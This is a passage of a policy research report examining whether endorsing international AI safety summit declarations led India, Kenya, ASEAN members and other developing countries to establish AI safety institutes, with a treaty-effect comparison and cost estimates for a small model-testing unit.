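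Part of the explanation is that India's ministry could act without anyone else's approval. IndiaAI could use a programme with its own budget, so the minister only had to announce the institute and officials only had to pick projects. Indonesia's ministry is waiting for the president's signature, and the Philippine proposals need a majority in both chambers. But India's route also means that no law requires the ministry to finish the institute or say when it will, and nearly two years after the announcement, the ministry still hasn't formally set it up.

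India also has more researchers to draw on. In a single funding round, more than 400 teams, companies and groups submitted proposals to work on watermarking, stress tests and similar problems. There are no comparable figures for Indonesia or the Philippines, but it seems unlikely that either could attract as many serious proposals.

Domestic industry probably helped as well. The government is paying for Indian foundation models, most recently the Chariot-1 models, which the company Chariot Artificial Intelligence built under the IndiaAI Mission, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). A government that promotes its own models wants people to trust them, and a safety institute is a good way to earn that trust. If any of these models becomes powerful enough, it would also give India something to evaluate under the Seoul Ministerial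 Statement's sentence on models "developed in our jurisdictions". But the same Mission funds the models and is incubating the institute that might have to criticise them. If the institute found Chariot-1 unsafe in Hindi, it would embarrass the Mission, which is a reason to give the institute a separate legal basis.

Summit hosting explains India's announcement of a safety institute better than its progress in setting one up. Co-chairing the Paris summit gave the ministry a deadline for the announcement, and the New Delhi summit gave the prime minister an occasion to repeat it. Any pressure from hosting to finish the institute should have peaked in February 2026, when delegations from some ninety countries were in New Delhi, but its formal constitution was still pending eight months later. Indonesia and the Philippines have hosted none of the four summits and, apart from the planned ASEAN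 AI Safety Network, have had little reason to announce anything comparable.

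## Would these bodies exist without the signatures?

Most of these bodies would probably exist without the signatures. Nigeria's AI centre, Rwanda's AI policy and Brazil's first AI bill all predate the Bletchley summit, and some governments that never endorsed the declaration have since announced similar bodies. The summits may have had more influence on the safety institutes that Kenya has planned and India has announced, but neither is operating yet.

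Whether these bodies would exist without the signatures is a matter of judgement. Comparing signatories with other countries is a misleading way to check that judgement unless one first asks why some governments signed.

### Keen governments sign

The UK government decided whom to invite to Bletchley, and it presumably preferred governments that already had something to say about AI. Governments with no interest in AI also had little reason to send a minister. The signatories were therefore more likely than other countries to set up AI bodies even without signing. If Rwanda does more on AI than its neighbours, some of the difference will reflect how interested its government already was in AI when it signed.

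Social scientists call this selection bias. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examines it in research on treaties and compares it to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If only the sick take it, comparing them afterwards with the people who didn't shows very little about whether the drug works. At the summits the bias probably runs the other way, because the governments that signed were already more likely to create safety institutions, which makes signing look more effective than it is.

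### A dispute about foreign currency

Von Stein's own case concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF), not AI. IMF members can accept Article VIII of its founding agreement, and those that do promise not to restrict ordinary payments abroad. When an importer's bill or an interest payment to a foreign lender comes due, the government has to make the foreign currency available. Accepting is voluntary but permanent. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes members that break the promise, so if members that accept restrict payments less, the promise itself might be the reason.

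Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that it was. Her explanation is that investors and traders notice a public legal promise, so a government that breaks it loses credibility with them. The data cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in about 26 per cent of yearly observations, compared with about 76 per cent for the others. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the two groups, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans. After allowing for these, Simmons still estimated that accepting made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

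Von Stein used the same data to examine when countries dropped their restrictions. Among countries that eventually accepted the agreement, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in the roughly four years before they accepted. IMF staff usually urged a country to accept only once it had removed most of its restrictions, so acceptance partly certified changes already made. She then built a statistical model that accounts for causes that can't be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. In this model, accepting made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. In her terms, the agreement mostly "screened" governments and did little to constrain them.

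Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that an agreement can do both. A government may improve its conduct because it is about to make a promise, in which case the improvement before signing is partly an effect of the promise. They also argued that most of the gap between the two estimates came from von Stein's other modelling choices, not her correction for selection. When they removed that correction from her model, the estimate rose only from 13 points to about 16.

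For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins tried to match each of 66 countries that had accepted Article VIII with a country that had not, but had a similar record on restrictions, trade, democracy and other factors. They found matches for 42 to 47 of them. In the year after accepting, the countries were about 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, although the margin of error was wide, from 4 to 43 points.

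In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) re-examined the question with a model that depends less on rigid statistical assumptions, and concluded that both sides were partly right. Accepting the agreement made the countries that did so about 6 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, on average, and the effect lasted for a decade. Countries that stayed out would have had to change their behaviour nearly twice as much, as one would expect if the agreement screened out reluctant governments.

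The size of the effect is still unsettled, but even 6 points looks optimistic for the AI summits. Article VIII is a precise and binding promise. The IMF publishes data that show whether governments keep it, and investors have money at stake. The Bletchley Declaration has none of these advantages. Article VIII also requires governments to refrain from something, whereas setting up a testing body requires them to act, and Simmons points out that technical capacity matters less for promises to refrain.

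Signing at Bletchley didn't screen governments well either. Accepting Article VIII is a useful signal because a country normally has to lift its restrictions first. Bletchley had no comparable entry requirement, so a signature shows that a government was interested in AI but is little evidence that it meant to build anything.

Nigeria's centre, Rwanda's policy and Brazil's first bill all existed before the UK announced the summit in June 2023. In these cases, which are the clearest, the signatories could not have been preparing for the summit in the way Simmons and Hopkins suggest countries prepared for IMF commitments.

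### Dates and documents

A rougher test, but one that works country by country, is whether each body or plan came after the signature and whether its founding documents cite a summit text.

| Body or plan | First appeared | Under way before Bletchley? | Summit texts in the founding papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's planned safety institute | March 2025 | No sign of it | Bletchley, as background |
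| Nigeria's AI centre | November 2020 | Yes | Too early for any |
| Nigeria's AI strategy | Draft in August 2024 | Yes, as a plan | One sentence on Bletchley |
| Rwanda's AI agency | June 2026 | Partly, since the 2023 policy proposed an AI office | None found |
| Brazil's AI bills | May 2023 and December 2025 | Yes | None in the government's memorandum |
| Chile's AI bill | 2023 | Unclear | None reported |
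| India's safety institute | January 2025 | No sign of it | None in officials' published remarks |
| Indonesia's AI roadmap | Still unsigned | Partly, since it carries out a 2020 strategy | None reported |

The Philippines is missing because its Congress has not passed any of its AI bills.

Only the Kenyan and Indian institutes clearly came after the signatures. The summit may well have given officials the idea for both, but neither country's officials cited the signature as a reason for having an institute.

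The documents alone can't show whether these bodies would exist without the signatures. Officials don't always name their influences, and a civil servant could have used the declaration in a budget meeting that left no public record.

The signature probably mattered most for Kenya's seat in the Network. All ten founding members had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so endorsement may have been an unwritten condition of membership. If it was, the four Kenyans who worked on the joint tests owe some of their experience to the signature. Endorsement can't have been enough, though, since the other seven governments had also endorsed the declaration and none of them got a seat.

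### A safety network led by a non-signatory

Malaysia did not endorse the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris texts, yet it led the creation of Southeast Asia's AI safety body. Digital ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) approved the project in Bangkok in January 2025. Malaysia's digital ministry then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), a release from MyDIGITAL, the government agency involved. ASEAN's leaders adopted the founding declaration at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025).

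Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists Indonesia and the Philippines among the ten participating countries. So these two Bletchley signatories joined a safety body that a non-signatory had organised.

Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes the network as voluntary. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* says its job is to support existing committees of ASEAN officials by pooling expertise, guiding policy and working with universities and companies. None of the published descriptions mentions testing models, so the network would score no better on the four marks than most of the bodies in the eight countries.

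The Kuala Lumpur office may not have opened either. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expected it to start work in early 2026, according to The Sun's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*. In January 2026, The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) still described the secretariat in the future tense, and no later report shows it operating. Malaysia stayed interested in the subject, and in November it called for ASEAN and China to cooperate on AI safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

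The documents mostly suggest that the idea came from ASEAN itself. MyDIGITAL lists four ASEAN plans and guides as the network's existing framework and cites no summit text. Kao (2025), speaking as ASEAN's secretary-general in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, gave a similar account, starting with the association's AI ethics guide of February 2024. This is localization in Acharya's sense, since a new idea was attached to existing committees.

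The one hint of the summits' influence is in The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025), which quotes Kao as saying that the network "aligns with global calls for an international network" on AI safety risks. That sounds like a reference to the Seoul Statement of Intent or the Network that followed it. If so, the summits influenced Malaysia without its signature. But the better explanation is probably that Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025, made the safety network one of its official priorities for the year, and wanted something to show for its term.

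### Eswatini and other non-signatories in Africa

Eswatini has announced a more detailed plan for testing AI than Kenya has. Its standards authority, ESWASA, and AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), the centre is to include a laboratory to test AI systems against international standards, taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure. AICE Africa's chief executive, John Kamara, wants Africa to rely less on outsiders to evaluate the AI it uses.

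The laboratory is only a proposal, and the centre will begin by modernising ESWASA's own operations, partly with a new AI platform for handling standards and inspections. The partners may later certify AI products, once they have accreditation, qualified people and validated methods. allAfrica reports no budget or staff numbers and mentions no summit text. The centre plans to use standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC that cover how an organisation manages AI and its risks, much of which an auditor can check without testing a model.

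Namibia's research commission opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute on 23 September 2026 to address four gaps found by a national assessment (Whitehead, 2026, *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*). There is no sign that it tests AI systems. Strategies and ethical principles are even easier to find than institutes among the non-signatories. Libya's prime minister announced an ethics charter and a national strategy in June (Whitehead, 2026, *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030*), and Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter in November (Whitehead, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*). A strategy in a signatory country is therefore very weak evidence that signing achieved anything.

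South Africa fits the opposite view better. It is one of Africa's largest economies and missed Bletchley and Seoul, though it endorsed the Paris Statement. It published a draft national AI policy only in April 2026. *South Africa's Draft national AI policy* (Whitehead, 2026) presents the draft as a turning point for organisations that use AI. By August, the headline of *Cape Town to host Activate SA Summit* (Patel, 2026) referred to an "AI policy reset". Kenya had a full strategy a year before South Africa had a draft policy, but Kenya's AI policy is also still a draft.

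| Country | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | What it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | No | No | No | Planned secretariat of the ASEAN network |
| Eswatini | No | No | No | Standards centre with a proposed testing laboratory |
| Namibia | No | No | No | National AI institute, no known testing |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes | Draft policy |

The New Delhi declaration of 2026 is no help in this comparison, because so many countries endorsed it.

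Malaysia, Eswatini and Namibia show that a government can get as far as most of the eight have without signing at Bletchley. They are a skewed sample, because a country usually gets noticed when it announces something. About 165 countries did not endorse the Bletchley Declaration, and on average they have probably done less about AI than the eight. That difference wouldn't show that signing worked, because the average non-signatory was never much like India or Brazil.

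### The richer signatories

The UK, the US, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and all six had safety institutes by the end of 2024. The eight governments endorsed the same text and none has a working institute, so the declaration can't explain the difference.

All six had also joined the smaller group behind the Seoul Statement of Intent, which is much more specific about institutes. The UK and the US had launched their institutes around the time of Bletchley, Japan had opened one in February 2024, three months before the Seoul statement, and Canada had set aside money for its institute that April. These governments probably supported institutes in Seoul because they already had them or had decided to create them, much as IMF members accepted Article VIII after lifting their restrictions. Their institutes are therefore weak evidence that a more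 specific promise works better. South Korea is a more plausible case of influence, because it opened its institute six months after hosting the summit. Germany and Italy agreed to the same statement and still had no institutes of their own when the Network launched.

Every country in that group is also rich, so nobody can separate the effect of the Seoul statement from that of wealth. Comparing the group with rich Bletchley signatories outside it, such as Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, would help. If those countries had built testing bodies at the same rate as the six, the statement would look unimportant.

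### Rival causes

The most important rival explanation is the attention AI drew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year before the Bletchley summit. Governments all over the world began working on AI policy soon afterwards. Any body a government founded in 2024 or later may have resulted more from this attention than from any summit.

Other causes fit some countries much better than others. For the bills in Brazil and Chile, European law is a better explanation than the summits, and it influenced Kenya's bill as well. For the strategies, donors and international organisations are stronger candidates, because they paid for the drafting or supplied the template. The EU and Germany funded Kenya's strategy, a German agency helped with Rwanda's policy, and Nigerian officials relied on UNESCO. The United Nations now has a blueprint for national AI strategies, which Lesotho was the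 first country to apply, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Lesotho Is First to Apply UN AI Blueprint*. African governments also have the African Union's 2024 strategy to follow, and a new African council will advise them on AI rules, as Njaaga reports in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*

The evidence on companies is thinner. Microsoft agreed to support India's institute. A group photograph in GovInsider's *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*, taken at a conference around the time of the network's launch, includes a Microsoft vice president and Malaysia's digital minister, but that is very weak evidence. World Economic Forum staff are in the same photograph, and the Forum has a firmer connection because the Malaysian centre that carried out the feasibility study belongs to the Forum's international network.

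China may have had some influence too. ASEAN's secretary-general spoke at a Chinese AI conference in 2025, while the network was in preparation, and said ASEAN was ready to work closely with China on AI, according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN promotes cooperation, safety in AI development* (2025).

Local scandals seem to produce rules more often than institutions. Deepfakes led the Indian government to change its IT rules and Chilean deputies to back a new bill, but no scandal in the eight countries has yet led a government to hire people to test models.

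The summits themselves could also have influenced governments whether or not they signed. Officials in Kuala Lumpur or Mbabane could read about the British institute as easily as officials in Nairobi, and both the ASEAN network and Eswatini's centre have "AI safety" in their names. A comparison of signatories with non-signatories can therefore show at most the effect of signing. If Bletchley made every government a little more likely to think about testing AI, the comparison would not show that effect.

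### What eight countries can show

None of the eight has a body that meets all four marks. Suppose signing had given each a 30 per cent chance of building one within three years, independently of the others. The chance that all eight would fail is then 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6 per cent, so an effect that large is unlikely. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the figure would be 43 per cent. The record is therefore decent evidence against a large effect on working institutions, but almost none against a small one. For comparison, Braumoeller and colleagues estimated their 6-point effect from 2,288 observations.

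A better study would use the matching method from Simmons and Hopkins. Researchers could pair each of the eight with a country that did not sign at Bletchley but had similar income, population and AI policy in October 2023. Rwanda might be paired with Senegal, and Indonesia with Vietnam. India has no plausible match, since the only country of its size, China, also signed. Seven pairs would still be too few for a reliable estimate. But the researchers could interview officials and read budget requests in both countries of each pair, and they might find a case where someone used the declaration to get a post or a grant that the other country never created. One well-documented case like that would be better evidence that the signatures had an effect than anything now public.

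## Whether money, staff and access to models are the real limit

Most of the eight governments could probably have built testing bodies if they had wanted them. A small unit that tests chatbots already on the market would cost less than a million dollars a year and would not need an agreement with the companies that make them. Hiring the staff would be harder, and the governments cannot yet test models before their release.

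### What existing institutes cost

The UK's institute started with £100 million and had more than 200 staff by September 2025, so it is a poor guide to the minimum cost of a testing body. Most other institutes are much smaller. The figures below come mainly from the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* and the Japanese Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan for strengthening Japan's institute. Currency conversions in this section use average exchange rates for 2024.

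| Institute | Published money | In US dollars | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | $50 million | No figure found |
| Singapore | S$50 million to set up, in 2022 | $37 million | No figure found |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | $36.5 million, or $7.3 million a year | No figure found |
| United States | $10 million for 2024–25 | $10 million | About 30 in 2024 |
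| Japan | ¥380 million, in a supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 | $2.5 million | 31, some of them shared |

The ranking is rough because the sums cover different periods and pay for different kinds of work. The EU AI Office, for example, also enforces the EU's AI law. Singapore's money was for a research centre on "trust technologies", which include privacy and identity tools, as iTnews Asia reported in *Singapore launches centre to research digital trust technologies*. Singapore got its AI Safety Institute quickly by giving this existing centre the role, working with the government's media and technology agency. Nigeria could do the same with its national AI centre.

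Canada's institute is an office in the industry ministry that relies on others for most of the research. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), the research organisation CIFAR funds projects that academics propose, and the National Research Council has worked on 13 projects that the government chose. India's hub-and-spoke plan is similar, but India lacks the central office. Canada contributed Telugu, Cantonese and Farsi to the Network's language tests. Most of the world's Telugu speakers live in India, which has plenty of engineers who could have done this work but is not a member of the Network.

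Japan is the most useful comparison because it shows how little even a rich country's institute can do with very little money. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) involves 12 ministries and agencies and five research bodies. Yet Japan's Cabinet Office concluded in April 2026 that a shortage of staff and money had kept the institute from building evaluation tools or evaluating models by itself, and that it had ended up writing guides for companies. That is a little harsh, since the institute ran some of the Network's language tests, but it did depend on other research bodies for datasets and on companies such as NEC for tools.

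In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for Japan to have an AI safety institute of about 200 people, like the UK's. The government put ¥8.8 billion (about $58 million) into strengthening the existing institute, 23 times the earlier sum. Japan had already endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the more specific Seoul Statement of Intent. So a government with plenty of money and a clearer promise than Kenya's or India's can still run a weak institute until a senior politician decides to change it.

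### A budget for ten people

The smallest government unit that could meet all four marks would have ten staff and test 20 released models a year in two local languages, with English for comparison. The test sizes below follow the Network's joint exercises, which used about 700 prompts for chatbots and 156 tasks for agents in each language.

| Item | Assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | A head at $60,000, five engineers at $40,000, three language specialists at $25,000, an administrator at $20,000 | $355,000 |
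| Benefits and payroll taxes | 20 per cent of salaries | $71,000 |
| Chatbot tests | 20 models × 700 prompts × 3 languages × 5 runs = 210,000 answers, at 5 cents each, and as much again for a judge model | $21,000 |
| Agent tests | 20 models × 156 tasks × 3 languages × 3 runs = 28,080 runs, at $1 each | $28,000 |
| Computing for open models | 2 per cent of the yearly cost of a computing project for African universities | $41,000 |
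| Extra human judges | 2,000 hours at $10 | $20,000 |
| Office, equipment and travel | A round guess | $100,000 |
| Reserve | 10 per cent of the above | $64,000 |
| **Total** | | **$700,000** |

Salaries are the largest item and among the least certain. Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a funding appeal for an AI safety research fellowship in Cape Town, puts the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow, including a stipend of about $9,400 (46 per cent). That stipend is equivalent to about $38,000 a year if the fellowship lasts three months, or $19,000 if it lasts six. The $40,000 for engineers is therefore at the generous end for an early-career researcher, but an experienced engineer with an offer from Google would want more.

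The computing figure comes from the *Africa Compute Initiative* of the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that funds research in poorer countries. IDRC is spending C$8.37 million on it over three years, or about $2 million a year. The prices per answer and per agent run are guesses. The human judges could check about 40,000 answers at three minutes each, more than a quarter of the chatbot answers in the two local languages. A unit would need that many checks because the automated judges did poorly in Kiswahili.

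Doubling these salaries would raise the total to about $1.2 million, and halving them would lower it to about $465,000. If model use cost five times as much, the total would be about $920,000. A middle-income government could afford the unit in any of these cases.

The total also looks reasonable compared with the cost of existing research labs in the region. The Kenyan lab described in IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)* costs about $360,000 a year, and the Ugandan lab in IDRC's *Makerere University Artificial Intelligence for Development Research Lab* costs about half that. The testing unit would cost roughly twice as much as the Kenyan lab and a tenth of the Canadian institute's original yearly budget.

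Ten people on this budget could find out whether popular chatbots give dangerous medical advice in Hausa, and publish the results every few months. They could not study whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, as the British institute does, because that takes specialists and secure premises.

### Which tests need a company's permission

A government needs only a paid account to test a released chatbot, as in the Brazilian example. If the model is open, the government's engineers can also download it, remove the safeguards and see how it behaves without them.

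Testers need a company's agreement to test a closed model before its release, when the company can still fix or delay it. The company may also give them a version without safeguards, which helps them tell whether a model can't explain how to attack a power station or merely refuses to. Testers with an ordinary account see mainly the refusal. They are also subject to the company's terms of use, and the company may suspend an account that sends hundreds of harmful requests.

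Few governments have such agreements. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the UK institute has privileged access to leading models, and the American one has agreements with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Japan's memorandum with Anthropic, from October 2025, is weaker. It covers sharing evaluation practices, developing tools and exchanging views on where the technology is heading. In December 2025 a committee of the governing party was still urging the government to make Japan's institute a place where developers bring unreleased models.

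No Global South government has announced an agreement to test models before release. Kenya's declaration with Anthropic and India's agreement with Microsoft come closest, but neither is known to include such tests. A government could have an unpublished agreement, but it would probably want people to know about it.

Companies have little to gain from sending an unreleased model to a government that has nobody to test it, so a lack of access doesn't necessarily mean that they are shutting these countries out. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal and partly flattery, but it suggests that a country should build a team first and ask for access later. A Kenyan or Indian team with a year of published results on released models would have something to offer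 the companies, especially in languages that they test badly.

A shortage of computing power is a more serious obstacle for some tests. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that this shortage makes complex automated evaluations of frontier models difficult for African groups. They cite an estimate that Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers. The shortage matters for running very large open models or experiments that need millions of answers, but much less for testing a closed chatbot, because the developer's data centre does the computing and the tester pays per answer.

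### Donors pay for skills and computing

Foreign funders already pay for much of the AI research in these countries, so they help decide what local researchers work on. In Kenya, most funding for AI research comes from foreign governments and multinational companies, according to Thiga (2026) in *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence*. The main sources include a joint UK–Kenya fund, Google, IDRC, and a science foundation backed by the Gates Foundation. Kenya's own National Research Fund opened a call for AI proposals on cultural heritage in 2025.

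The largest relevant aid programme is AI for Development, or AI4D, which IDRC runs with the UK's foreign ministry. IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* puts it at more than C$100 million (over $73 million) for 2025 to 2029. The money goes to university labs and datasets, policy research, applications in areas such as health and farming, and the expansion of successful projects. AI4D lists 58 projects and labels one of the first 40 as being about safety.

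A few others come close. IDRC's *HealthAI* is a four-year, C$513,000 project to help African health regulators deal with AI. That is less than US$100,000 a year, but it strengthens existing regulators, as people who consider institutes the wrong measure would recommend. The £2.75 million AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact pays for "evaluations" in a different sense. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* explains that they measure which AI tools bring real benefits. Such a trial might show that a tutoring app raises exam results, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that the app also gives a depressed teenager bad advice.

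The summits themselves produced even less for testing. USAID's $3.8 million was for building capacity in general, and audits are only one of many things the Paris platform might fund. There is no record of any donor offering one of the eight governments a grant to set up a public testing unit. This weakens the case that governments lack the will to do so, because the simplest test is whether they would accept outside money for it, and apparently nobody has tried that.

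Donors have not made signing a summit declaration a condition of funding. AI4D supports labs in Uganda, Senegal and Ethiopia, and its one safety project is in South Africa. None of these four countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

### One institute for a continent

That project grew out of the same circle as the most developed plan for a shared institute. In August 2025 Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI Safety Institute that would

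- test AI models developed in Africa,
- study the risks of AI in the region and develop policies to deal with them,
- obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models,
- help governments and regulators build capacity, and represent African priorities abroad.

They also called for a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages.

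The case for sharing is strong, because most African countries have little to build on. A global index found evidence of work on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 11 of the 41 African countries it covered. Its data end in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. Languages such as Kiswahili and Hausa are also spoken in several countries, so separate national units would repeat one another's tests.

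The ten-person budget suggests how much countries could save by sharing an institute. Once the engineers and software are in place, each extra language adds about $62,000 a year for one more specialist, some human judges and more model use. Covering 25 languages would cost about $2.1 million, or perhaps $3 million if the unit needed more engineers. Twelve separate national units with two languages each would cost $8.4 million. A shared institute would also be a more attractive partner for AI companies than any one of its members.

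Segun and colleagues do not give a cost, a host country or a funder for the institute. They wrote that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office, although one of them, Stephanie Kasaon, was also on the Kenyan team in the Network's tests, which is named "Kenya AISI" in the test reports. Kasaon's affiliation on the paper is the AI Action Lab, not a ministry, so the team probably included people from outside the government.

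The nearest thing to the proposed institute is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which opened at the University of Cape Town in October 2025. IDRC and the UK's foreign ministry fund it through AI4D but have not announced the amount. It is AI4D's twelfth university lab in sub-Saharan Africa and the first devoted to policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*. The UK government said the hub would develop tools to detect risks in several African languages.

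There is no sign that the hub has published a test of a model. The Global Center on AI Governance co-leads the hub, and the main hub project described in its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) is a register of AI harms to women and girls, which researchers are compiling with community organisations. The register is a good basis for deciding what to test. The hub's other leader, the UCT AI Initiative, closed applications in August 2026 for a master's fellowship in AI governance and "harm mapping". The hub also has no mandate from the African Union or any government, so it would not meet the first mark even if it began testing models.

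A second group, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Its 15 member organisations include a responsible AI centre at IIT Madras and an African languages hub, so it could be good at testing language models. Kenya's technology envoy and a senior IndiaAI official spoke at the launch. But the network is a civil society group, and neither the Kenyan nor the Indian government is known to have offered it money or a public role.

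Pooling is also politically difficult because governments have to agree on who pays, where the office goes and whether it may publish results that embarrass a member. Even a secretariat can take a long time to set up, as the ASEAN AI Safety Network shows. Each country would still need a regulator able to act on the results.

### Is a small budget a choice?

Critics can point out that most of these governments already spend heavily on AI and could pay ten people if they wanted to. The ten-person unit would cost $3.5 million over five years, about 0.3 per cent of Kenya's KSh 152 billion plan. India's AI programme is worth more than $1 billion, and only about 0.2 per cent of it is for safety.

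Safety gets a small share of AI funding in rich countries too. Canada set aside C$50 million for its institute in the same package as C$200 million for start-ups and AI adoption through its regional development agencies, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Even after the increase, Japan's ¥8.8 billion is only about 2 per cent of what the government put into AI in its latest economic package. But a small share of a large budget still paid for an institute in both countries, so safety's small share better explains why India or Kenya might have a modest unit than why either would have none.

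A better reply is that the money is not interchangeable. Part of Kenya's total may come from companies and donors, and a ministry can't turn a company's data centre into salaries. A data centre is also a single purchase that can bring a minister publicity, while ten engineers need paying every year, and finance ministries tend to resist permanent posts, sometimes for good reasons.

Hiring is the hardest part, even for Japan. Its Cabinet Office plans for the country's safety institute to have 60 staff in the fiscal year that began in April 2026 and 100 within about three years, well short of the 200 the prime minister asked for. It has asked other ministries to lend 13 officials, and the governing party wants the institute to be free to pay more than civil service salaries. A ministry in Nigeria or Indonesia would have the same trouble hiring, with far less money.

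Limited resources are a good explanation for a slow start, but they don't explain why most of the eight governments haven't tried. No report shows that one of them advertised for model testers and found none. Kenya had at least four people with relevant experience by July 2025, and India received more than 400 proposals in a single round of safety grants. In India, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, the Philippines, Nigeria and probably Kenya, the lack of a small testing unit seems mainly a matter of priorities.

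Rwanda is the exception. In 2023 the government and its partners had found only about $1.2 million for its whole AI policy, and testing at $700,000 a year would have used that up in less than two years. Since then, the Gates Foundation and others have put roughly $17 million into the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. A year of testing would cost about 4 per cent of that, so whether to fund it is up to the donors as much as the government.
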